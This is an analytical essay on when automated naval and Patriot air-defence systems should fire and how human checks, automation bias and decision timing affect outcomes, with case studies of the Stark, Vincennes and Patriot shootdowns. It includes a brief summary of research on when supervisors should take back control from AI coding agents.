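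*Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (2026) models two attackers that hide their top speeds from a defender, which then plans its pursuit for the wrong speeds. The deception helps the attackers only if a fully informed defender could have stopped at least one of them. Moving slowly can also backfire, and once the deception has worked, the attackers have to reveal their true speeds before the defender can revise its plan.

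If the opponent knows the firing threshold, each side's best rule depends on what the other does. Suppose there are 100 attackers and 1,900 harmless contacts, and 19 of the harmless contacts look slightly unusual. Each attacker can either look slightly unusual and cause a loss of 100 if it gets through, or look entirely ordinary and cause a loss of 60. If the crew never fires at slightly unusual contacts, every attacker will choose to look that way. Attackers will then make up 84% of those contacts, so the crew should fire. But if the crew always fires at them, every attacker will switch to the ordinary approach, and the crew will shoot only at harmless contacts.

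| Crew's rule for slightly unusual contacts | Attackers' best response | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Never fire | All look slightly unusual | 10,000 |
| Always fire | All look ordinary | 11,700 |
| Fire at half, chosen at random | Either approach is equally good | 8,850 |

With the random rule, an attacker expects to cause a loss of 60 either way. If about 71 attackers look slightly unusual, p for those contacts is at the threshold. Neither side then gains by changing its behaviour, which makes this a Nash equilibrium.

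Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, find the same pattern in a general model of spam and computer intrusion. The defender should choose at random among several thresholds, and the attacker should imitate only the kinds of normal behaviour that still allow a profitable attack. Their attacker keeps the gains even when caught, whereas an attacker whose missile is shot down does not, so their formulas would need changing for a ship. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) proves that a related game, with a cap on false alarms, also has an equilibrium in random strategies. *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the $M$-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022) covers tests that can stop early, but its equilibrium holds in the limit of very long tests, whereas a ship may get only three reports.

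A commander could hardly defend a random decision to shoot down an airliner. Keeping the criteria secret and changing them from time to time has some of the same effect as randomising, until the opponent works them out by watching. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) analyses an adversary that can alter the evidence whether or not an attack is under way. At sea, such an adversary might try to make harmless traffic look threatening, and benefit if the defender fired at it.

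### Finding the errors that would change the decision

The simplest remedy is sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to see when the decision changes. The next table shows the results for firing after two "hostile" reports and after three, with k falling from 0.8 to 0.75 during the wait for the third. Each entry gives the range of the input in which firing is still better than never firing.

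| Input | Assumed value | After two reports | After three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.05 | above 0.044 | above 0.0055 |
| Reliability of each report | 90% | above 89.4% | above 81% |
| Chance that a report copies the one before | 0 | below 1.5% | below 24% |
| W | 300 | below 341 | below about 2,880 |
| Kill probability | 0.8, then 0.75 | above 0.70 | above 0.08 |

After two reports, the decision depends on nearly every number being right, but after three, most of them can be badly wrong without changing it. An independent report therefore protects the crew against errors in its other estimates as well as reducing the expected loss.

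However, changing one input at a time can be falsely reassuring. Suppose the prior is really 0.02, each report has a 10% chance of copying the one before, and W is 500. If the model has only one of these wrong, firing after three reports is still the better choice. If it has all three wrong, correcting them lowers p to 0.81 and raises the threshold to 0.87, so the crew should hold fire.

### Rules for doubtful probabilities

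Sometimes a crew does not know how likely its reports are to share a fault. A worst-case, or minimax, rule picks the action whose largest possible expected loss is smallest. A minimax-regret rule picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an action's loss and the loss from the best action in the same circumstances. The table applies to a crew that has received two "hostile" reports and can still get a third, independent one.

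| Action | Expected loss if the first two reports are independent | Expected loss if the second copied the first |
|---|---|---|
| Fire now | 73.2 | 210 |
| Never fire | 81.0 | 32.1 |
| Wait, and fire if the third report is "hostile" | 32.0 | 30.8 |

Waiting is best in both columns, so the crew does not need either rule or any estimate of how likely copying is. If the crew can no longer wait because the firing window is about to close, holding fire is better than firing under both rules. The largest regret is 178 from firing and 8 from holding.

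Worst-case rules can favour firing. A crew that knows nothing about p and applies the minimax rule compares W with M, so if W were 90 it would fire at every unidentified contact. Under the minimax-regret rule, the crew would instead compare W with kM, which is 80, and hold fire. Neither rule accounts for how rare attacks are. Dritsoula and colleagues consider worst-case assumptions too pessimistic for most real opponents, who have aims besides harming the defender. A defender that always plans for the worst also gives its opponent a reason to create doubt.

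Papayiannis (2022), in *A Robust Decision Making Framework for Optimal Strategy Selection in Warfare*, offers a compromise. A commander deciding what share of a force to commit to battle has models from several experts and trusts some more than others. In the simplest version, with one expert's model Q₀, the value of an action a is

V(a) = min over Q of { E_Q[U(a)] + θ d(Q, Q₀) }

Here Q is any alternative probability model, E_Q[U(a)] is the average benefit of action a if Q is true, and d measures how far Q is from Q₀. The commander picks the action with the highest V. If θ is very large, only models close to Q₀ affect V, so the commander is trusting the expert. If θ is close to zero, the commander is choosing based on the most damaging model. The method handles doubt consistently, but somebody still has to choose θ, which is no easier to justify than W.

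### Keeping ignorance separate from probability

A hostile probability of 0.5 might mean that half of many similar contacts turned out to be attacking, or that there is no information about the contact. Farrell's transferable belief model distinguishes these cases by letting a source assign belief to "attacking", to "not attacking", or to "either", which represents ignorance. With no information, all the belief goes to "either".

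Suppose the combined evidence gives 0.72 to "attacking", 0.08 to "not attacking" and 0.20 to "either". The support for an attack is then between 0.72 and 0.92. The static firing threshold of 0.79 falls within that range, so an officer can see that the decision depends on the missing information, which a single figure would not show.

In Farrell's calculation, two tracks cross. Before the crossing, one has a belief of 0.9 in the first type and the other has a belief of 0.9 in the second. After it, each track has a belief of 0.09 in each type and 0.82 in "either". A new report then gives one track a belief of 0.9 in the second type. After conversion to a probability, the result is 0.9. Ordinary probability gives 50% after the crossing and 90% after the new report, so both methods lead to the same decision. The advantage of using beliefs is that the display shows how little anyone knew between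 the crossing and the new report.

The conversion can also undo the caution, because it divides the "either" share equally between the possibilities. If a crew starts with no information and one report assigns 0.9 to "attacking", the converted probability is 0.9 and the crew fires. If only 5% of contacts are attacking, the correct probability is 0.32. A crew that admits it doesn't know the base rate still needs to find it out. Hammond, who tested a related method for ranking threats to a ship, expected it to give more realistic results than simpler methods but found the mathematics considerably more complex, which matters when an officer has only seconds to question the result.

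### Judgement without a model

An experienced officer who decides without a formula still has to estimate how common attacks are, how reliable the sensors are and how bad each mistake would be. Hammond expects a decision aid to use essentially the same information as the officer. The officer's unstated estimates may be no better than the model's, and nobody can check them. With M = 100 and k = 0.8, an officer who fires at p = 0.32 is acting as if W were below 38. Once someone writes that number down, a superior can challenge it before the next patrol.

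Human judgement can still account for things that nobody thought to put in the model. Devitt retells a story by Paul Scharre, a former US soldier, about a girl in Afghanistan who herded goats around his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. Scharre and his team did not treat her as a target, though a machine built to follow the law might have.

A wrong prior in shared software affects every ship that uses it, whereas officers on different ships misjudge the prior in different ways. An operator who sees a probability as high as 0.81 on the screen may also accept it without question.

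## When does a human check improve the decision?

In the model, having a person check a contact before the weapon fires adds evidence but takes time. The check helps if the person can recognise harmless contacts that the system has mistaken for attackers, and can answer while a shot is still useful.

### A person as a late report

Suppose that at p = 0.81, after two "hostile" reports, the system asks an officer instead of firing at once. The officer considers evidence that the two reports did not use, such as a radio reply or an airline timetable, and correctly identifies 90% of attackers and 90% of harmless contacts. If the delay again lowers the kill probability from 0.8 to 0.75, asking the officer has the same effect as getting the independent third report considered earlier, and cuts the expected loss from 73.2 to 32.0.

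An officer who always agrees with the system adds no evidence and only delays the shot, which raises the expected loss to 77.3.

The general condition is that the evidence must be worth more than the delay. Let a be the chance that the officer approves a shot at an attacker, and b the chance that the officer approves a shot at a harmless contact. The kill probability is k₁ before the check and k₂ after it. The check lowers the expected loss if

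(1 − p)(1 − b)W > pM(k₁ − k₂) + pM(1 − a)k₂

The left side is the expected loss that the officer prevents by refusing to fire at harmless contacts. The right side is the loss from delay plus the loss from refusing to fire at real attackers. In the example, the officer prevents a loss of 51.3, while the delay adds 4.1 and the mistaken refusals add 6.1.

With these figures, any officer who is right more than 55% of the time about both kinds of contact improves on firing at once. The check can also help when the officer sometimes copies the system. If the officer does so with probability c and otherwise judges independently, the expected loss is 32.0 + 45.2c, so the check is worth having until c reaches about 0.91.

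Yet even an independent officer who is right 90% of the time raises the expected loss when p is above 0.96, or when p = 0.81 and W is below about 59. With W = 30, asking the officer has an expected loss of 26.9, which is worse even than the 26.0 from waiting for the answer and then firing regardless. This can happen because the crew must obey a veto, even when it would ignore a sensor report too weak to change the best decision.

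An officer's independence from the computer is much harder to check than the officer's accuracy. An officer who sees the same display as the computer's other users, with the contact already labeled, may be right 90% of the time and still repeat the computer's mistakes.

### Will the answer come in time?

A person on the loop is in a race with the weapon, and has to notice the contact, understand it, decide and press a button before the shot leaves. Response times in such tasks tend to have a long tail of slow answers, which a lognormal distribution can represent. In this distribution, the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. The chance that a stop arrives within t seconds is

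s = Φ(ln(t/m) / σ)

where m is the median time, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose that m is 20 seconds and σ is 0.5. Both values are invented, though m is not far from the 15 seconds that Prengaman and colleagues gave for a typical manual decision. A stop arrives in time in about 79% of cases if the person has 30 seconds, but in only 8% if the person has 10. For a 95% chance, the person needs about 45 seconds. In the time budget calculated earlier, nearly every stop would come within the 78-second firing window for a missile at 300 m/s, but only 54% would come within the 21-second window for one at 900 m/s. If the same person handles two contacts in turn, the chance of finishing both within 30 seconds is about 17%.

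If the person doesn't answer in time, the ship fires when that person is on the loop and holds fire when they are in the loop. The next table compares the two arrangements using the same officer, who is right 90% of the time. In both, the ship takes any shot at the end of the available time, with a kill probability of 0.75.

| Time available | Answers in time | Loss at p = 0.81, on the loop | Loss at p = 0.81, in the loop | Loss at p = 0.60, on the loop | Loss at p = 0.60, in the loop |
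|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 8% | 73.5 | 76.9 | 126.4 | 57.6 |
| 20 s | 50% | 54.6 | 56.5 | 83.3 | 45.8 |
| 30 s | 79% | 41.5 | 42.2 | 53.1 | 37.4 |
| 60 s | 99% | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.9 | 31.9 |

When the officer has a minute, the system's default action hardly matters. With ten seconds, the officer has almost no effect, so the outcome depends on that default. At p = 0.60, never firing has an expected loss of 60, and an on-the-loop system with ten seconds available has more than twice that.

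The two arrangements differ only when no answer comes, so the extra loss from requiring approval is

(1 − s)[pk₂M − (1 − p)W]

The expression in square brackets is positive when p is above the static firing threshold for the later shot, which is 0.80 here. Being on the loop is therefore better above this threshold and being in the loop is better below it, however fast or accurate the officer is. Putting a person on the loop is thus a poor way to make up for a system that fires on weak evidence, because when time is short the system will usually fire before the person can intervene.

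Andrews, Artelt and colleagues (2009), engineers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, studied how much time a ship can spare for a human decision. In *Integrated Electronic Warfare Systems aboard the United States Navy 21st Century Warship*, they simulated a ship that defends itself against cruise missiles with interceptors and electronic measures. They first planned a fully automatic system, but kept a person involved because of the need to tell friends from enemies. They allowed an operator 4 seconds to veto the system's chosen response, 15 seconds to choose among several, and 30 seconds to operate the system manually.

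Andrews and colleagues concluded that the ship could tolerate only a few seconds of human delay. In the most demanding scenario, they recommended that the system give the operator only a veto before it acted. Their conclusion applies directly to ship defence because they modelled the kind of engagement at issue here. However, the three times in their model were assumptions with small random variations, not measurements of operators at work.

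The four-second veto is especially doubtful. With the response times assumed above, fewer than one stop command in a thousand would arrive within four seconds. An officer who has watched the contact for a minute and already decided that it is an airliner could press a button that quickly, but one who first looks at it when the system signals that it is about to fire could do little more than let it go ahead. A short veto is therefore useful only if the officer starts assessing the contact well before the veto period begins. For this reason, some proposed rules on automated weapons include a minimum decision time.

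*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)* (Jones, Kress and colleagues, 2020), a later study from the same school, divided the time that an incoming threat allows among the steps from detection to assessment. It assigned decisions to people in a low-stress scenario, to people with computer assistance in two moderate-stress scenarios, and to a fully automated system in a high-stress one. Its proposed future work includes the timing of human decisions. The two studies can help a designer work out how long a person has to decide, but not how well the person can judge in that time.

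### Authority without influence

A person can make the final decision on every shot and still rarely change what the system would have done. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure the person's causal responsibility, which is the share of the outcome that comes from the person and not from the system. Causal responsibility is separate from legal liability and from the duties an organisation gives the person.

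Their measure uses entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. The entropy of an outcome Z is

H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log₂ P(z)

where the sum runs over the possible results. It is zero if the result is certain and one bit for the toss of a fair coin. Let Z be whether the weapon fires and Y be the system's classification of the contact. The person's share of responsibility is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about whether the weapon will fire once the system's classification is known. If the classification determines whether the weapon fires, no uncertainty remains and the person's share is zero. If the classification has no bearing on that, the share is one. In the general version, Y also includes everything the system has measured and inferred.

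When the model is applied to a weapon, its four main inputs are the proportion of contacts that are targets, the sensitivity (d′) of the person, the sensitivity of the system, and the relative seriousness of the two kinds of error. Signal detection theory uses these inputs to give the probability of each combination of classification and human decision, and the entropies are calculated from those probabilities.

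In the running example, suppose the system makes one report on each contact, the officer judges the contact independently, and the ship fires only if both the report and the judgement are "hostile". The system labels 14% of contacts hostile, and the officer approves firing at 5% of all contacts, or about a third of those labelled hostile. The entropy of firing is 0.286 bits. Knowing the label reduces this to 0.132 bits, so the officer's share of the entropy is 46%. If the officer approved every shot, that share would be zero.

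The officer's share also depends on the time available, which Douer and Meyer's model leaves out. If the ship instead fires at every contact labelled "hostile" unless the officer stops it, the officer's share is 39% with 30 seconds available and 7% with 10 seconds, given the response times assumed above. Douer and Meyer point out that their model gives a person in the loop and a person on the loop the same share, because it treats pressing a button to approve a shot and not pressing one to stop it as the same choice. That is reasonable when there is plenty of time to decide, but not when a fast missile is approaching.

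Their main example is an automatic weapon that searches an area where one object in five is a target, with an operator who can always overrule it. If the two are equally sensitive, the operator's share is between 40% and 60% when both are good and between 60% and 80% when both are poor. The share falls below 20% once the system's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and it is close to zero at more than three times. The model assumes a perfectly rational operator, not a lazy or frightened one, who knows exactly how good the system is and therefore nearly always follows a much better one.

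The operator's share is larger if the designers and the operator disagree about which errors are worse, because the operator then has to discount recommendations that reflect the designers' priorities. When their criteria are very different, the operator's share can rise from less than 10% to between 40% and 50%, even if the system is three times as sensitive as the operator. A captain on a peacetime patrol near an airline route would face this problem if the navy had tuned the software for a major war.

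Douer and Meyer conclude that a demand to keep a human in the loop can be futile, and may expose operators to blame for outcomes they hardly affected. Their argument about influence is sound, but influence doesn't always improve a decision. An operator who ignored the system and tossed a coin before each shot would have a 100% share of the influence. Regulators who set a minimum share would therefore reward arbitrary interference unless they also checked whether the operator's changes reduced the expected loss. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) extends the approach to past events, with one measure for repeated use of a system and two for a single incident. These measures might help an inquiry decide how much an operator could have changed.

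### What people did with better and worse systems

The ResQu model describes how an ideal operator would behave. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested it with 60 students, who played a factory inspector accepting or rejecting items according to their length. Defective items were longer on average, but the two groups overlapped. A classification system gave a red or green signal for each item. For half of the students the overlap was large, so their own sensitivity was low. Every student worked with both an accurate and an inaccurate system, completing 100 trials with each, the first 50 mainly for practice.

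The table compares the students' predicted and measured shares of responsibility. The last column is the sensitivity that student and system achieved together.

| Student's d′ | System's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share | Combined d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 77% | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 87% | 85% | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 2.6 |

The predictions were fairly good except when students with poor information used an accurate system. These students should have followed the signal almost every time, but they often overruled it. Their checks made the decisions worse, lowering sensitivity from the 2.3 that the system would have achieved alone to a combined 2.0. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability. But in the equal pairings, the student and the system did better together than either should have done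 alone.

A second experiment with 30 students repeated the weak pairing and found almost the same share, 43%. These students also used an equally sensitive system with a much more cautious setting, which caught 99.6% of defective items but flagged 65% of good ones. As the model predicted, they relied on it far less, and their share rose to 85%.

The students had 30 seconds to look at each item, nobody was in danger, and 40% of the items were defective. A ship's officer has less time and sees attacks far more rarely than the students saw defects, so the experiment's numbers should not be applied to weapons. But the experiment shows that a person with poor information can make a good classifier's output worse while trying to help. An officer whose only independent evidence is a blurred camera image could easily do the same.

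### Do people follow wrong advice?

The students relied too little on an accurate system, whereas much of the concern about automated weapons is about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system more than its accuracy warrants. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) give two fatal accidents involving Patriot batteries in 2003 as an example. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, they tested for the bias among about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

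Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described the adviser's training and testing as either extensive or incomplete. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

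Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. Adjusted for other differences, it rose from 20% among those with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Participants who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who had got every one right.

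These differences are modest, and a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was correct. A person who never changed an answer would show no automation bias in this experiment but would also gain nothing from a good system.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated good advice from bad and added a military sample. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey (2022) who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The study used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

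| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same, counting only trials with wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures account for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Their 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the civilians, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They switched in 8.5% of trials when they had read that the adviser was extensively tested and in 4.6% when they had read that its testing was incomplete. What the civilians had read about testing made almost no difference to how often they switched.

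Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways. They were students at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries, and the two surveys were three years apart, during which AI progressed rapidly. During practice, the cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the civilians only 52%. The adjustment can account only for differences that the surveys measured.

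The last row of the table is also hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues read it as algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice because it comes from a machine, but acknowledge that some participants may have been confident in their first answer. The number of trials is also close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure probably includes many people whose first answer already matched the advice.

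In the running example, an officer could copy the system up to 91% of the time before the check became useless. Switching to wrong advice in 8% or 18% of trials is not quite the same as copying, but it is far below that limit. If officers on watch behaved like these participants, automation bias would weaken human checks but would not make them useless.

There are reasons to expect officers to do worse than the participants. The participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, which helped keep their judgement independent, whereas an officer usually sees the computer's label first. They could also check the advice by looking at the aircraft, while a radar operator may have only the track the computer used. And the advice in the experiment was wrong so often that they had little reason to trust it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found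 that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers might therefore check least carefully when a defensive system has been right for months.

The experiments also tested only one form of automation bias, acting on a wrong recommendation. They could not test failure to act when a system gives no warning, the form that might leave a ship undefended. No one has shown that a cadet's response to a picture predicts what an experienced naval officer will do when a missile may be approaching.

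As in the experiment, a navy could ask officers to record their own identification before the display shows the computer's. This would make the check more independent but slower. The extra seconds hardly affect the kill probability when an aircraft is two minutes from coming within range, but they could use up the firing window when a missile is 20 seconds away.

### When to take back control

Besides deciding whether to check a single contact, a commander has to decide how long to leave a system in automatic mode and when to return to human control after something goes wrong. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for AI agents that write software and carry out other long tasks.

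In their model, errors come in clusters. An agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file, and the result may mislead it again. They represent this with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In simplified form, with one type of error, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tⱼ)

where μ is the background rate, the tⱼ are the times of past errors, and φ is the extra risk from each one, which fades with time. A supervisor can let the agent work alone or take charge and spend effort on checking, which reduces φ. Human control is more reliable but costs more, and each change of control has a cost of its own.

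Yan and colleagues first checked whether past errors help predict new ones. They fitted models to records of coding agents and tested them on 78 other sessions containing 52 errors. Including the history of errors improved the predictions. It also did so in a second dataset, which had 9,017 decisions by AI agents, 270 of them failures. Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and the labels for the coding errors were provisional.

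They then trained a program to choose when to hand over control in a simulation. It balanced quality, risk and cost better than either permanent human control or permanent automation. In the standard case, a supervisor who started with the AI in charge took control 46% of the time. This fell to 0.9% when each error raised the risk of other errors by half as much, and rose to 74% when it raised that risk by 50% more. The cost of human control mattered as much. Raising its fixed part from 75% to 125% of the standard value cut human control from 76% to 14% of the time.

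The idea of clustered errors also applies to automated engagement, although Yan and colleagues did not study weapons and their figures do not apply to ships. One faulty IFF set or one layer of air that traps radar beams can cause a series of wrong identifications. A crew that discovers one such error has reason to distrust the system's next report and to switch out of automatic mode until someone finds the cause.

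Two assumptions limit the model's use at sea. The first is that the supervisor learns of each error promptly, whereas a crew may discover only hours later that it fired at a harmless aircraft. The second is that the supervisor can choose only the rate at which control changes, not the exact moment. At a rate ν, the chance of taking control within h seconds is 1 − e^(−νh), so if the average wait is 20 seconds, the chance of taking control within 10 seconds is only 39%. Yan and colleagues exclude emergency overrides for this reason. Their model could inform a choice between modes over a whole watch, but not a decision to stop a particular shot.

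A version of the model for ships would also need a different penalty for human control. In a software project the penalty is mainly the supervisor's time, whereas on a ship it is the expected loss from firing later. That loss is small while the radar shows only distant aircraft, but it can become very large within seconds when a missile crosses the horizon. A crew that has left automatic mode because of a fault may then have to choose between a system it has good reason to distrust and a human decision that will probably come too late.

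## What do real failures show about these decisions?

Official inquiries have examined four cases in enough detail to compare them with the models. The crew of USS Stark missed an attack in 1987. The crew of USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and the crew of USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in 2024. In each case, the defenders had badly misjudged the probability that a contact was hostile before they had to decide whether to fire, and none of the decisions was a close call near the firing threshold.

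### USS Stark: a missed attack

On 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, the Stark was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf. At 8 p.m., according to the timeline in War on the Rocks' *Red Sky in Morning*, another American ship reported tracking an Iraqi Mirage fighter. The Stark's captain knew of the fighter five minutes later, when it was 200 nautical miles away. At 8.55 he asked why the Stark's own radar did not show it. An operator changed the range setting and found the fighter at 70 miles.

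At 9.02 the fighter locked its radar onto the ship. The operator asked to warn the pilot by radio, but the tactical action officer, who was responsible for the ship's defence, replied, "No, wait." The fighter turned towards the ship at 9.05, but the team on watch did not notice. Two minutes later the fighter launched the first of two Exocet anti-ship missiles from 22.5 miles away. The Stark's crew did not call the pilot until 9.08. Both missiles hit soon afterwards, and 37 sailors died.

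The U.S. Navy's formal investigation, released in redacted form (U.S. Navy, 2018), describes a crew that had settled on a harmless explanation for the fighter's approach. The officers on watch assumed it would pass no closer than 11 miles and prepared to collect data for a routine report, though they knew it could carry Exocets, which had a range of about 38 miles. The captain was in his cabin, the weapons control officer's post was empty, and the sailor who operated the Phalanx gun and a fire-control radar had left on personal business. The gun stayed on standby, nobody armed the decoy launchers until seconds before the first hit, and the ship fired nothing.

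A low prior probability of attack was understandable because Iraq was not at war with the United States. But Iraq had carried out 153 of the 248 attacks on ships in the region between March 1984 and June 1987, according to figures in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992). A radar lock should have raised the probability further.

The more serious mistake was to wait without preparing. With its consoles empty and its gun on standby, the Stark had almost no chance of shooting down a missile, whatever its officers believed. Wayne Hughes, a naval tactician whose figures War on the Rocks cites, found that warships under missile attack had a 68% chance of being hit if they offered no defence and a 26% chance if they mounted a credible one. By those figures, a credible defence would stop about 62% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If the loss is taken as 37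 deaths, getting the weapons ready would have saved an expected 0.2 lives even if the officers had put the probability of hostility at only 1%. It would have required calling two people back to their posts. Hughes's figures come from different ships in different wars, but preparing would have been worthwhile even if they were far off.

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, concluded that the ship could have defended itself without taking the first hit if the crew had used its systems properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The Navy let the captain and the weapons officer resign without courts-martial. A House committee also investigated but interviewed only enlisted sailors, so the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* gives more weight to the Navy's inquiry, which cross-examined everyone involved.

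### USS Vincennes: what the data showed and what the crew reported

After the attack on the Stark, American captains in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which made clear that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained this in his comments on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Intelligence reports had also warned of an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend in 1988, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the airfield at Bandar Abbas, which airliners also used.

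Local directives required crews to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An airliner leaving Bandar Abbas therefore started with the same label as a fighter. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, ordered this guidance corrected after the shootdown.

On 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off for Dubai, on a course towards the ship. The ship's tapes recorded what its sensors detected, which differed sharply from what the captain, Will Rogers, heard.

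| | Recorded data | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing, and above 13,000 feet at the time of firing | Falling by 1,000 feet a mile |
| Identification signal | A code of the type that airliners use, apart from one stray military reply | A military code associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3 or 4 miles from its centre | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

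The stray reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had pointed the IFF equipment at the area around Bandar Abbas, and its range setting stayed fixed as the airliner moved away. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a signal from the airfield to the ship. The reply did not appear again, but the operator had already announced an F-14.

The false altitude came from a petty officer who repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending. Three other people on watch supported this, but the investigators could not tell whether they had reached the conclusion independently. If they had not, their agreement added no evidence. The officer advising Rogers accepted the reports without checking the altitude on his own console. The large screens Rogers was watching could not show altitude.

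Flight 655 was in view for seven minutes and five seconds before Rogers decided to fire. He knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes and made the final decision in less than one. He had already obtained permission to fire at 20 miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away, apparently because it was emitting no radar signals. The aircraft was covering 5 or 6 miles a minute, so waiting gained him about two minutes. Waiting would be the right choice under the models, but the new evidence he received was a false report that the aircraft was descending, which reached him 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

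The ship sent seven of its ten radio challenges on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. The other three, on the civilian distress frequency, gave the airliner's ground speed, which differed from the speed on the pilots' instruments, so the pilots may have thought the calls were for someone else. To the ship's crew, the airliner's silence seemed to confirm the threat.

### Disputes over the official account

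Crowe and Crist both supported Rogers but disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it would have settled the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He dismissed the other evidence on similar grounds, because an attacker might transmit a civilian code or fly in an airway to disguise itself.

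These points are correct, but they don't justify ignoring the evidence. Suppose a civilian code, a position in the airway and a steady climb are each three times as likely from an airliner as from an attacker. If they are independent, together they cut the odds of attack by a factor of 27, which lowers a hostile probability of 0.5 to 0.04. If they are not independent, because an attacker imitating an airliner might produce all three at once, they count as one piece of evidence and the probability falls only to 0.25. Under either assumption, the recorded data supported holding fire far more strongly than the reports did.

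How sure Rogers needed to be before firing depends on how much harm an attack would have done. Counting only deaths, let W be the 290 people on the airliner and M the 37 who died on the Stark. With k = 0.8, the static firing threshold is 0.91. If an attack would instead have killed the Vincennes's whole crew of about 400, the threshold falls to 0.48. Crowe's defence of Rogers is easier to accept under the second assumption.

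The cause of the false altitude reports is also disputed. Crist attributed them to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that does not fit. Dotterway, a US Air Force captain, compared the recorded data with the witnesses' recollections and concluded that the crew had confused two aircraft because of a problem with track numbers, the labels that tell contacts apart. This supports Rogers's explanation. Dotterway relied on unclassified records and interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the result, so the thesis is a serious alternative but not decisive. If it is right, the crew assigned accurate data to the wrong aircraft, and calmer people might have made the same mistake.

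The governments disagreed about blame. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, while Iran called the shooting reckless. Crowe publicly acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes was in Iranian territorial waters when it fired. A ship that close to an airfield has only minutes to judge any aircraft that takes off. The U.S. Department of Defense ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure issued after the inquiry. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting liability.

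### Patriot: rare errors among thousands of flights

Patriot is a land-based system, but its crews face the same choice as a ship's crew. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with such systems, calls Patriot one of the first American weapons to use lethal force in combat with little direct human oversight. He describes two operating modes, semi-automatic and automatic. He considers the human side of automation often the hardest part to get right.

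During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that the software had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

The board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as the system had in many training exercises. Batteries often could not combine their data with data from other radars, and some had weak links even to their own battalion headquarters. The Patriot protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach might have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

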